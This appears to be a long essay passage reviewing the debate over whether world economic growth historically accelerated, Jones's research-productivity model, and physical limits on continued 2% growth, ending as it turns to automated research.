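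### How good are the ancient figures?

Most of the population figures in this debate come from the 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) examined how they produced their estimates. McEvedy and Jones admit to having almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and none for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, yet they give totals for both. Their figures for Burma start in 400 BC, but the evidence consists of a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards.

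McEvedy and Jones filled such gaps partly by analogy. They gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. About 35% of the countries in their atlas grow by the same percentage between the years 1 and 1000. They also inferred populations from how many people they thought a given kind of economy could support, so estimates of ancient economies based on these figures partly reflect McEvedy and Jones's opinions of those economies.

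Specialists have criticized the atlas harshly. The economic historian Gregory Clark called it "largely a work of imagination" for the years before 1820. Maddison, whose database supplies many of Roodman's figures, relied on the atlas extensively for the period before 1500. By Guinnane's count, Maddison changed only 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500.

Ancient China and Rome both took censuses, as Roodman pointed out in his essay for Open Philanthropy, but a world population total also needs figures for everywhere else. Even for North America just before European contact, which scholars have studied intensively, recent estimates range from 1.2 million to 6.1 million people.

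The population estimate for the year 1 matters most. McEvedy and Jones chose about 170 million, the bottom of the 170 to 330 million range that other historians have proposed. They defended the choice by saying it fitted better on the "exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed described population growth. Caldwell and Schindlmayr, two demographers whom Guinnane cites, called this "a dangerous circularity". The estimate relies on an assumption about the curve's shape, so it can't independently test that shape.

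The population estimate for the year 1 also affects whether growth appears to accelerate. In Roodman's series, world population grows by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.064% a year from then to 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if the population in the year 1 was 330 million, growth slowed from 0.044% to 0.019%. The two rates would be equal if it was about 237 million. Christiano, who disagreed with much of the essay, accepted that an error of this size could easily have produced the apparent acceleration. Kremer had thought that the atlas's assumptions worked against his theory, but if the 330 million figure is right, they worked in its favour.

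*Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) gives the margins of error that Roodman used. Its database also draws on McEvedy and Jones, but gives a range for each date. The table compares these ranges with two invented population histories to show how much variation the ranges allow. In one, population grows by 0.05% every year. The other follows a hyperbolic curve with B = 0.5, and its growth rate rises sixteenfold between 10,000 BCE and 1700.

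| Year | Estimate, with range (millions) | Constant growth (millions) | Accelerating growth (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4.4 (under 0.01 to 8.9) | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 5000 BCE | 19 (2 to 36) | 18 | 7.4 |
| 1 CE | 232 (58 to 406) | 223 | 67 |
| 500 | 253 (101 to 406) | 286 | 104 |
| 1000 | 323 (176 to 568) | 367 | 185 |
| 1700 | 592 (444 to 740) | 521 | 650 |
| 1800 | 943 (802 to 1,086) | 548 | 849 |

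Both invented histories stay within every range up to 1700. The constant-growth history first falls outside the range in 1800, by which time everybody agrees that growth had sped up. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues chose ranges wide enough to cover extreme possibilities, so the truth is probably closer to their central estimates. But those don't settle the matter either, because they imply growth of 0.03% a year from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, 0.05% from then to the year 1, 0.03% to the year 1000, and 0.09% to 1700.

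The rival models also share their underlying data. Hanson (2000) took most of his series from DeLong, who followed Kremer in using McEvedy and Jones for the period after 10,000 BC. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rates in DeLong's data rise roughly in line with the size of the economy, but it is analyzing much the same numbers.

### Roodman's reply

In a comment on the essay, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had focused on the wrong value of B. Rejecting B = 1 counts against Kremer's simplest model, but any B above zero still produces a singularity. He suggested that if the essay was about B = 1, a better title would be "Was Kremer (1993) wrong?"

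Garfinkel called this a completely valid criticism. He had started by testing B = 1, then rewritten only parts of the essay to test whether B was above zero. One reason was that the radiocarbon charts might barely distinguish B = 0 from B = 1, but could not detect smaller differences. He said that with perfect data, he would call growth before 1700 consistent with the hypothesis only if the estimate of B was not significantly below 0.5.

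His own interval, which runs up to about 0.5, only just reaches that standard. It is compatible with both no acceleration and enough acceleration to produce a singularity, so Roodman's reply weakens the essay's argument against acceleration. But the reply isn't evidence of acceleration before 1700, because Roodman's estimate of 0.55 comes from a series that includes the Industrial Revolution, when everyone agrees growth sped up.

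The two men also used the data for different purposes. Garfinkel was mainly testing Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution, so the centuries before it mattered most. Roodman wanted to extrapolate, which gave him no reason to discard the best-measured centuries. Garfinkel accepted this too, but doubted the extrapolation would be reliable. When a quantity's growth rate has recently increased, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits. He thought such an increase more often turns out to be a change from one phase to another, after which the hyperbola predicts badly.

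Roodman also complained that Garfinkel had no explicit statistical model. Any curve will fit any data if the errors can be as large as needed. To compare curves, a researcher has to make an assumption about the errors, for example that one year's error doesn't help predict the next year's, and then check whether it holds. Kremer had made such checks, and Roodman thought Garfinkel too dismissive of them. He conceded, though, that the data were so bad that fancy mathematics might not give more insight than an informal argument.

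### Jumps or a noisy curve

With so little usable evidence from before 1500, the disagreement turned on which account was more plausible to begin with.

Christiano favoured continuous acceleration with random variation because it needs fewer assumptions than a series of three exponentials, which has to specify three growth rates and the dates of two transitions. He also thought the exponentials fitted the period after 1500 very badly, because growth kept rising for centuries instead of switching from one steady rate to another. Garfinkel replied that a transition between two kinds of economy need not be tidy, especially when it spreads unevenly around the world. Part of the early rise in growth may also have been luck, since potatoes and maize from the Americas let the Old World feed many more people.

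Garfinkel started from the idea that foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to grow in different ways. Nomadic foragers cannot accumulate much equipment. Farming economies before 1800 depended on plants and animals for nearly all their energy, most of their people were poor and uneducated, and organized research hardly existed. He cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, and that because labour was expensive and coal was cheap, England became the first place where it was profitable to develop machines that replaced workers with fuel. On this account, the Industrial Revolution depended on particular circumstances, and world population explains little of it.

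Christiano answered that a long list of differences makes a sudden jump harder to explain. If seven things affect growth and each changes at its own time, overall growth changes gradually, so a jump requires all seven to change together. Garfinkel thought they had changed within the same few centuries, perhaps because some of them caused others, but he admitted that no account of these causal links was fully satisfying.

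Roodman similarly argued that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every economic revolution were already present twelve thousand years ago and took a long time to grow large enough to notice. He knew of no simple equations that would produce jumps from the state of the economy at the time. He still found jumps quite plausible, because his own model had not predicted nineteenth-century growth.

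Neither side won this argument, and Garfinkel called the two accounts at least comparably plausible. His essay does show that the ancient figures add very little to what we already knew. They can neither confirm nor rule out that growth accelerated steadily for ten thousand years.

In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky considered what would remain of his argument if Garfinkel were right. He called the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration. If better data undermined that fit, he would give up Roodman's extrapolation and rely on Hanson's growth modes, which also suggest a dramatic change within a century or so. Growth theory would still imply that some technologies could cause an explosion, though he would have less evidence that such theories describe the real world. Growth has not been constant on either account, so he would still reject the idea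 that an explosion would break a long pattern of constant growth and therefore needs exceptional proof.

Karnofsky's assessment is fair, but he concedes more than he acknowledges. If history consists of two jumps, a third would have precedents, but it would not be "right on trend" in the way that explosive growth would be on a continuing curve.

### No acceleration since 1960

Data for recent decades are far better, and they show that both output and population have grown more slowly since the 1960s. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline.

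In a hyperbolic model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, so the importance of the slowdown depends on how much the economy grew during it. The economy grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 2019. Those sixty years are a small part of the twelve thousand since 10,000 BCE, but they contain about 3.1 of the 15.5 doublings, or a fifth. With B = 0.55, the growth rate should have more than tripled over those doublings. Christiano accepted that the slowdown was unlikely under continuous acceleration, but noted that it was also unexpected under Hanson's model.

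American growth has been steady for much longer. Income per person has grown 1.7% a year since 1820, rising roughly 29-fold. The population grew more than thirtyfold in the same period, and the number of researchers grew far more. If the growth of ideas were proportional to the number of people who might have them, income growth should have sped up enormously. Much of the acceleration in GWP after 1820 came from faster population growth and from more countries adopting industrial methods, and neither can keep speeding up indefinitely.

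Scott Alexander's essay *1960* describes the break in the trend as the moment the singularity was "cancelled". He plots the world economy's doubling time at each date, and the points fall close to a straight line that would reach zero in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 the points depart from the line, and doubling times stop getting shorter.

The chart makes the pattern look neater than it is. Its horizontal axis shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which compresses ancient history and stretches out the last few decades. A curve that reaches infinity in 2100 would also look almost straight on this axis until recently, then level off, so some of the apparent break could come from the choice of 2020. Growth rates measured directly also stopped rising, so the evidence for a slowdown does not depend on the chart.

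### Why richer people stopped meaning more people

Alexander's explanation is the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, thanks to better food, sanitation and medicine. Birth rates stay high for a few decades, so the population grows very quickly. Then birth rates fall as well, often below the level needed to replace the parents. South Korean women had about six children each in 1960 and 0.72 in 2023, while average income rose more than twentyfold.

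Economists give several reasons for the fall in births. Parents who expect their children to survive need fewer of them. Schooling has become longer and more valuable, so many parents have fewer children and spend more on each. Higher wages for women increase the income a family gives up when a mother stays at home, and contraception makes it easier for people to have only the children they want.

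The demographic transition broke the feedback loop between people and ideas at the step where extra output led to extra people. Above a certain income, more output now goes with fewer births.

Alexander adds that industrial machines replaced only part of what extra people had done. A tractor does the work of many farmhands, but "tractors can't invent things". Rich societies can still get more researchers by sending more people to university, but this has a limit that population growth did not. He concludes that hyperbolic growth stopped because there was no longer a reliable way to turn money into researchers. Such growth could therefore resume if machines could do research.

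Alexander also offers a more speculative account of the Industrial Revolution, which he credits to Christiano. In this account, total output stayed on its old curve, and income per person rose because, as in Kremer's full model, output began to grow faster than people could reproduce. He finds this fascinating but warns that it depends on eyeballing heavily transformed graphs and ignoring many outliers. British data are a poor test because repeated plagues held down the population for three centuries.

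### Jones's model of research and growth

Although the broken link explains why growth stopped accelerating, it doesn't by itself explain why American growth stayed nearly constant while the number of researchers rose. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model that explains this.

Romer's model of 1990 made the growth rate of technology proportional to the amount of skilled labour in research. Jones pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers doing research had risen about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, with no increase in growth. He therefore allowed ideas to get harder to find as technology advances. In a simple version,

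growth rate of A = c·R/A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers, c is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces a constant growth rate, as in Romer's model. If β is above zero, each advance lowers the growth rate that a given number of researchers can sustain.

For the growth rate to stay constant, R has to rise as fast as A^β. Since A^β grows β times as fast as A, this gives

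long-run growth rate of A = growth rate of R/β

In the long run, how fast technology improves depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. The number of researchers affects how advanced technology is, but not its long-run rate of improvement.

Suppose that β is 3 and technology is growing by 1% a year. Doubling the number of researchers overnight raises growth to 2%. But new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. By the time technology is 26% better, A³ has doubled and growth is back at 1%. The extra researchers have made everyone permanently better off but have raised the growth rate only temporarily. To keep growth at 1%, the number of researchers has to rise by 3% a year, which means doubling about every 23 years.

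The next table follows the same economy for a century under three assumptions about the number of researchers.

| Researchers each year | Number after 100 years (start = 1) | Growth of technology after 100 years | Technology after 100 years (start = 1) | Technology in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise by 3% | 20 | 1% a year | 2.7 | Grows by 1% a year forever |
| Stay constant | 1 | 0.25% a year | 1.6 | Grows without limit, but ever more slowly |
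| Fall by 1% | 0.37 | 0.13% a year | 1.4 | Never passes 1.59 |

With a constant number of researchers, A³ increases by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps shrinking. Technology still passes any given level eventually, but after a thousand years it is only about three times as advanced as at the start.

A shrinking population has a worse result. Each generation of researchers is smaller than the last, so the total amount of future research is finite, even over infinite time. In the example, all future research equals a hundred years' work by today's researchers, and technology approaches but never reaches a ceiling 59% above its present level. This ceiling doesn't depend on the limits of physics, so such a world could stagnate far short of technological maturity.

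Jones analysed this possibility in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) and named it the "Empty Planet" result, after a book about population decline. Living standards stop improving while the population falls towards zero, so total output shrinks. Many countries already have too few births to keep their populations constant. The result depends on two assumptions, that nothing replaces human researchers and that births stay below this level indefinitely. The second is a strong assumption about how people will behave in several centuries.

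Population growth also explains only a small part of recent progress. Jones estimated in 2002 that about 80% of the growth in American income per person between 1950 and 1993 came from two temporary sources: people spent longer in education, and a rising share of workers did research. Such increases can keep income growth above its long-run rate for decades, and they can happen to be steady. But they can't continue forever, because time in school is limited by lifespan and the share of workers in research can't exceed 100%. Steady American growth may therefore be less likely to continue than its two-century record suggests.

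### Research has become less productive

Jones's model predicts that research productivity will fall over time. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues measured it as the rate of technological improvement divided by research effort. They calculated research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

Computer chips were their clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of around 35% a year. To keep up that pace, the industry had to increase its research effort 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The average researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year.

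For the American economy as a whole, research effort increased 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, while the growth it produced fell by almost half. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep the growth rate constant. Research productivity also fell in medicine and in work on crop yields, though the rate of decline varied considerably.

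This measure of research productivity defines progress in percentages. A 35% increase adds far more transistors to a chip today than it did in 1971, so the average chip researcher now adds more transistors than ever. Percentages are still the right choice for explaining growth rates, but a 41-fold fall in research productivity doesn't mean that researchers now achieve almost nothing.

Measurement problems could also change the size of the decline. Much research spending goes into things that hardly appear in productivity statistics, such as weapons or treatments that extend life, and firms may spend money on copying competitors or defending their patents. But these problems are unlikely to remove the decline, because the same pattern appears in chips and crops, where progress is easy to measure.

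The decline in research productivity also gives a rough estimate of β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find as technology improves. In the chip industry, research productivity fell by 7% a year while the technology improved by 35%, so β is about 0.2. In the whole economy, it fell by about 5% a year while technology improved by less than 2%, and the published estimate of β is 3.1. Research productivity fell faster for chips only because chips improved so quickly. A given percentage improvement in technology made new ideas harder to find by much less in the chip industry than in the whole economy.

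### How growth could accelerate while ideas got harder to find

Growth could have accelerated in the past even as research productivity fell. Kremer showed this with a version of his model that includes diminishing returns. In a Malthusian world, better technology also increased the population, so more people were looking for ideas.

Kremer assumes that a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people, so doubling A multiplies the population by eight. If β is 2, doubling A also makes ideas four times as hard to find, but eight times as many people look for them, so the growth rate doubles even though research productivity has fallen by three quarters. Once the demographic transition stops population from growing in response to better technology, ideas keep getting harder to find and nothing automatically compensates.

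The argument works only if β is below 3. At 3, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential, and above 3 growth slows. The estimate of 3.1 for the modern American economy is very close to this boundary. Garfinkel likewise noted that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if modern data are used to estimate a key parameter.

This is a serious but not decisive problem for the smooth curve. Kremer thought that land's share of output was probably smaller than the third he assumed. If it was a quarter, a 1% improvement would support 4% more people, and growth would accelerate even with a β of 3.1, though only slowly. That β was also estimated from laboratories since the 1930s, so it may be wrong for farmers in 3000 BC, who learned mainly from practice and from their neighbours.

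### What each reading implies for an explosion

If growth really did accelerate until the demographic transition, the past is evidence that the feedback loop is powerful when all its links work. In that case, the last sixty years aren't evidence against an explosion after the broken link is repaired. But Roodman's curve can't predict when such an explosion would happen, because it is based on the assumption that the link never broke.

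His date would also be too early as an estimate of when the singularity would arrive if growth began accelerating again. In a hyperbolic model without shocks, the time left before the singularity is 1 divided by the product of B and the growth rate. With B = 0.55 and the 7.1% growth that his model predicted for 2019, that is 26 years. With the 3.6% that the economy actually averaged in the 2010s, it is about 50 years. A new technology could make growth accelerate faster or slower than either figure implies, since the curve was fitted to farming economies and machines might not follow it.

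If history is instead a series of jumps, the plateau since 1960 is not evidence against another jump. Garfinkel thought that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. The next could still be centuries away. Christiano suggested assuming a significant chance of acceleration each time output doubles, which now takes about twenty years, and lowering that chance somewhat because growth has been slow for decades. He summed up the historical evidence as "maybe, maybe not", but considered even this a large change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past.

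Roodman drew a stronger conclusion from the same uncertainty. His model's average forecast of future output is infinite, so giving it even a tiny weight alongside a conventional forecast makes the combined average infinite. This is a good reason not to ignore extreme outcomes, but the infinite average comes from the part of the equation that he agrees must fail. If the model included any physical limit on output, its average would be finite, and the combined average would depend on how much weight the model was given.

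The Industrial Revolution may also have been a single transition that is now largely complete. If so, the historical trend would not support an explosion, and the case for one would depend entirely on what some new technology could do. This reading doesn't support steady growth at today's rate either. If Jones is right, and human researchers remain the only source of ideas, growth in income per person will slow towards zero once their number stops rising.

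## 2021: the argument that present growth cannot last

*This Can't Go On* starts by asking how long the economy can keep growing at its present rate. This question takes much less data than extending the historical trend, which requires estimates of how many people were alive in the year 1.

Karnofsky begins with the world growth people are used to, which generally runs between slightly below zero and about 7% a year. Nobody alive remembers anything very different. Each year brings changes, but most people can take a few extra years to adapt to them. He then notes that growth like this is only a couple of centuries old. This premise doesn't depend on the shape of the historical curve, since Garfinkel and Roodman both accept that growth was far slower for most of history.

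His remaining premise is that growth at this rate cannot continue for another 10,000 years, and he supports it with a calculation about atoms.

### Counting atoms

Karnofsky assumes growth of 2% a year, which is below the world average, because he wanted the rate for economies that are already rich. Poorer countries can grow quickly by copying them. In the American data he used, growth was 2.5% a year for 2000 to 2020 and 2.05% for 2015 to 2020.

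At 2% a year, an economy grows tenfold about every 116 years. In 8,200 years it does so about 70 times:

1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

He estimated the number of atoms in the galaxy by dividing the highest estimate he found of the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 trillion suns, by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. He got about 5 × 10⁶⁹, which he rounded up to 10⁷⁰. The economy 8,200 years from now would therefore have to contain several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy.

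The count of atoms is far too high, because most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter, which does not consist of atoms. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) uses a mass of 1.5 trillion suns, of which about 6.5% is ordinary matter, leaving roughly 10⁶⁸ atoms. Because growth is exponential, using this smaller number brings the date forward by only about 230 years. Nobody could collect all these atoms in time anyway, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and a spacecraft can cover at most 8,200 light-years in 8,200 years.

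A different growth rate changes the date more. *How long can we sustain economic growth?* (Smith 2024) puts average world growth since 1820 at 2.68% a year. At that rate, the economy would reach 10⁷⁰ times its present size in about 6,100 years.

Karnofsky adapted the calculation from the blog Overcoming Bias, where Hanson (2009) had argued in *Limits to growth* that present growth could not last ten thousand years. Hanson assumed that the economy would keep doubling every 15 years (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*) and calculated that it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ over that time.

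### Energy runs out sooner

The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), did a similar calculation for energy. People use about 18 trillion watts, and their use has typically grown by 2% to 3% a year over the past century. Murphy assumes 2.3%, which multiplies energy use by ten each century. In just over 400 years, energy use would exceed all the sunlight reaching the earth, and in about 1,300 years it would exceed the sun's whole output. After another 1,100 years it would match the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy, although even light takes far longer than that to cross the galaxy.

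The table uses Karnofsky's 2% growth rate for both calculations so that they can be compared. The energy rows assume that energy use grows as fast as output.

| Limit | Multiple of today's level | Doublings needed | Years at 2% growth | Years if output doubled annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the earth | 9,400 | 13 | 460 | 13 |
| The sun's whole output | 2 × 10¹³ | 44 | 1,550 | 44 |
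| One present-day economy per atom in the solar system | 10⁵⁷ | 189 | 6,600 | 189 |
| One present-day economy per atom in the galaxy | 10⁷⁰ | 233 | 8,100 | 233 |

The galaxy has about ten trillion times as many atoms as the solar system, but at 2% growth the extra atoms delay the limit by only 1,500 years.

Waste heat could stop energy growth on Earth even earlier. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Murphy calculates that after a little over 400 years of 2.3% growth, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, shorten this to about 300 years. In climate models, extra heating equal to between 10% and a little over 21% of present sunlight sets off a runaway greenhouse effect.

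Murphy expects energy growth to end well before any of this could happen, because it has depended on a growing population and a one-time stock of fossil fuels, and it already seems to have slowed over the past fifty years.

These dates apply to energy, and output has been growing faster than energy use. Abbot and Malani find that output per unit of energy rose 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020. If that continued and population stayed constant, income per person could grow 1.2% a year without any increase in energy use. If income per person instead kept growing at its recent 1.7%, energy use would rise only about 0.5% a year, and the waste-heat limit would be 1,500 to 2,000 years away. Moving power generation and heavy industry into space would delay it further.

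Efficiency can't keep rising forever either. Murphy's example is lighting, which has become far more efficient since the candle. LEDs are ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs, but they are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light.

Abbot and Malani also built a model in which technology, labour, energy and other capital produce output. Its forecasts are extremely sensitive to how quickly ideas get harder to find (β). With β at 2.5, the median of Bloom and colleagues' estimates for different industries, the economy reaches the waste-heat limit in under 100 years. With β at 1.1, it takes less than 200 years, and with β at 0.9 the economy never reaches the limit.

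The early dates come from the odd assumption that output keeps growing at its historical rate whatever happens to innovation. When technology improves too slowly, energy has to make up the difference. By the paper's estimate, energy accounts for only about 2% of production, so replacing a little missing innovation takes a huge amount of extra energy. In a real economy, growth would probably slow long before anyone built enough power stations to supply it. The results are therefore a poor guide to when the earth would overheat, but they do show how much continued growth relies on continued innovation.

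### Does value need matter?

Economists object to these calculations because GDP measures what people will pay for, which can grow without using more material. A good novel, for example, uses no more paper than a bad one. In a 2009 reply to Hanson on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that "economics is about value, not matter". He expected working virtual reality within a century and asked why growth of 1% or even 10% a year couldn't then continue forever in simulations. He suggested that everyone could rule a private utopia, and that few people would care whether it was accurate down to the microscopic level. The Center for Stateless Society's *Misunderstanding "Infinite Growth"* quotes a similar argument from a 2022 book by Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley, who say that the number of atoms is limited but the ways to arrange them are virtually infinite.

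Tupy and Pooley are right about the number of arrangements, but most arrangements are worthless. A pack of cards with two jokers can be in more than 10⁷¹ orders, which exceeds Karnofsky's count of atoms in the galaxy, yet the pack sells for the same price in any order.

Murphy replies to the economists with an argument about prices. Suppose physical production stops growing when it makes up half of the economy, while the rest grows fast enough to expand the whole economy tenfold per century. Physical goods would be 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200, so food and energy would eventually cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes. But everyone needs them and the supply is fixed, so a single rich person could buy them all and raise the price. Murphy concludes that their share of spending must eventually stop falling, and that economic growth stops when it does.

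The first half of this is plausible, but the second half doesn't follow. Statisticians remove price changes when they measure growth. If households always spent a quarter of their income on the same quantity of food and energy, the other three quarters could still buy more and better services every year. Real output would then grow at about three quarters of the rate of those services. Scarce resources can therefore slow growth without ending it, and whether growth continues depends on how much better the services could get.

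Karnofsky (2021), in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, tries to answer that. He grants that an economy of the required size is conceivable, because somebody might invent an experience so good that people valued it at 10⁸⁵ of today's dollars. If one person had it, the economy would be about 10⁷¹ times as large as today's, using only the 10²⁸ atoms of a human body.

He argues that, given such a valuation, a risk-neutral person would happily accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having the experience. If every atom in the galaxy were a person who took this gamble, they would probably all die.

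In his second illustration, Karnofsky implausibly values the best second of a person's life at as much as the whole world now produces in a year. He then imagines every atom in the galaxy as a person living a year made up entirely of such seconds. He values this at 3 × 10⁷⁸ times today's economy, which growth of 2% a year would reach in 9,150 years. He uses ten times too many seconds in a year, but the corrected figure is still about 9,000 years. For 2% growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become about 20 billion times as valuable.

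The gamble is not fully convincing because it depends on a million times more income being a million times more worthwhile. Average American income is about 29 times what it was in 1820, but hardly anyone would accept a 28 in 29 chance of death to avoid living on an 1820 income. Karnofsky himself calls his assumption about risk "iffy".

Hanson had proposed a gamble that makes some allowance for this, by assuming that satisfaction rises only with the square root of income. Suppose growth could raise living standards to 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence. A person living at subsistence would then turn down a guaranteed twentyfold raise to roll 69 ten-sided dice and win the higher standard only if every die landed on the right number. That choice still seems absurd, but many economists assume that satisfaction rises more slowly, with each doubling of income adding the same amount. On that assumption, growth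 by a factor of 10⁷⁰ amounts to 233 equal improvements, which is a lot but not obviously beyond what people could experience.

Physics limits value, but the limit may be very high. Sandberg and Manheim reason, as Bostrom did about machines, that a finite region of space must have a best possible state. They calculate that all the space people could reach in 100,000 years could store at most 10¹³⁴ bits, enough to write down a number with about 3 × 10¹³³ digits. Growth of 2% a year over that time would multiply the economy by a number with only about 860 digits. The finite number of states therefore rules out endless growth, but not 2% growth for 8,200 years.

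To get a nearer-term limit, Sandberg and Manheim have to assume how much a given amount of matter can produce. In one calculation, they turn the mass of the galaxy into 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, each producing as much every year as the whole world does now. Over 100,000 years, this is an annual return of only 0.1% on everything humanity could invest today. If each person produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, the return would be 0.3%. These assumptions seem absurdly generous, but no law of physics determines how valuable a person's output can be.

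Karnofsky says he never meant the calculation as a proof that 2% growth would be impossible. His best argument is that making matter that valuable would probably require people to understand what they value and how to arrange atoms to produce it. He expects a civilization with that understanding to rearrange its matter and approach the limit fairly quickly. He sees no reason why it should spread the improvement over 10,000 years at exactly 2% a year, and a trend only two centuries old is a weak reason to expect that it would.

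### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

If steady growth has to end, Karnofsky sees three main possibilities. In stagnation, the economy approaches its maximum size, growth stops, and people argue about how to divide what there is. In an explosion, growth speeds up until the economy reaches its limits. In a collapse, a catastrophe wipes out humanity or sets civilization back so far that it never regains today's growth. He adds that something else might happen.

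The limits on atoms and energy only set a latest date by which steady growth must end. After 300 more years at 2%, the economy would be about 380 times its present size, which might strain the planet but would be far below the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy. A person could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect ordinary growth for the next ten generations.

The change could also be too gradual for anyone to notice. Suppose growth is 2% a year now and the rate halves every 200 years, to 1% in the 2220s and 0.5% in the 2420s. The economy would level off at about 300 times its present size. Even if energy use rose by the same factor, it would be only about 3% of the sunlight that reaches the earth. Growth would have faded over several centuries without an explosion, a catastrophe or reaching the ultimate limits.

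Very slow growth could last much longer. At 0.2% a year, the economy would double every 350 years, faster than it did in the farming era, and would take about 80,000 years to reach one present-day economy per atom in the galaxy. Such growth falls between Karnofsky's stagnation and business-as-usual scenarios. Technology and institutions could change a great deal over that period, even though people would notice little change within one lifetime.

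Karnofsky doesn't think stagnation is the most likely outcome, because growth has accelerated over the long run. That reason depends entirely on the historical record, and growth has not accelerated since about 1960. The argument about the limited number of atoms adds no further support for an explosion.

Physical limits mean that an explosion would have to be short. Karnofsky calculates that an economy doubling every year could continue for at most about 250 years, and one doubling every month for at most 20. Even these maximums are too high, because they assume the economy could use the whole galaxy, and nobody could get more than 20 light-years from the earth in 20 years. An economy with little more than the atoms of the solar system would have to stop doubling monthly after about 16 years. If its energy use grew as fast as the economy, it would need more energy than the sun produces in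 under four years.

For collapse, Karnofsky relies on *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord argues that climate change, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI are more dangerous than natural risks such as asteroids. Murphy is more worried that growth itself will cause a collapse. He cites *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report whose computer models tracked population, industry, food, resources and pollution. In most of its runs, civilization collapsed before 2100 because the damage from overuse took decades to appear, and by then it was too late to adjust. Abbot and Malani note that critics faulted the report for ignoring improvements in productivity. It is too early to say whether the models were wrong, but their results come from feedbacks on Earth, not from the number of atoms in the galaxy.

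Karnofsky also argues from the calculation that this century will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time, since today's rate cannot last for more than about 82 more centuries. If the limit is real, this follows, and the present would be very unusual compared with the millions of years that might come after it, though not compared with the next century or the one 5,000 years from now.

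### Counting discoveries

Science and technology have no equivalent of GWP, so Karnofsky gauged how fast they had advanced using *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which describes the most important inventions and discoveries in order, from stone tools to high-temperature superconductors. The book starts in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the time after 1500. A second dataset, which starts in 800 BC and ranks historical figures by how much space reference works give them, has over ten times as many science entries after 1500 as before.

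He concedes that such works may favour the recent past. He still believes the overall picture is accurate, partly because economic growth shows a similar pattern with a later start, as we would expect if growth follows science after a delay. The bias could be large, though. People bred maize from a wild grass over thousands of years, for example, and a chronology can hardly list each improvement, because nobody recorded them.

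The number of people also matters. The book covers the 11,500 years from 10,000 BCE to 1500 in at most 101 pages, and the period from 1500 to the late 1980s, when it ends, in 553 pages. The number of pages per year therefore rises more than a hundredfold. But Roodman's population figures imply that about two fifths of all the years people lived between 10,000 BCE and the late 1980s came after 1500, so the number of pages per year of human life rises only about eightfold. Much of the increase in discoveries is therefore what one would expect if more people have more ideas. The rest could come from literacy, printing and universities, or from better records.

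Splitting history at 1500 also can't show whether discovery has sped up since then, or since 1960. Counts of scientific papers are more useful for recent centuries. Lutz Bornmann, who studies scientific publishing, and two colleagues estimated in 2021 that the number of publications had grown by about 4% a year since the seventeenth century, doubling roughly every 17 years. On average, the scientific literature has grown faster than the economy.

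But papers differ in how much progress they represent. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA counts as one publication, and so does a paper reporting a small improvement to a glue. The number of papers also depends on how many scientists there are and how universities reward them. A researcher whose promotion depends on publishing has a reason to split one result into three papers.

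At 4% a year, the number of papers published annually rises about sevenfold in fifty years. If each paper had raised productivity by the same percentage, economic growth in the leading countries would have risen about sevenfold too. Instead, growth has stayed roughly constant or fallen, which fits the evidence that research has become less productive. The page counts and paper counts both show that people now do far more science than before 1500, but we can't tell from them whether progress is still speeding up.

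## Since 2021: whether automation could restart the acceleration

With births falling and ideas getting harder to find, an explosion would need something to take the place of the missing researchers.

### Closing the broken loop

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky imagined a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that instantly copies whoever steps inside. A laboratory could copy its best scientist as often as it could afford to. The copies would have ideas of their own, some of which would raise output and so pay for more copies. Software that could do everything a human mind does would have much the same economic effect, because anyone with a spare computer could copy it.

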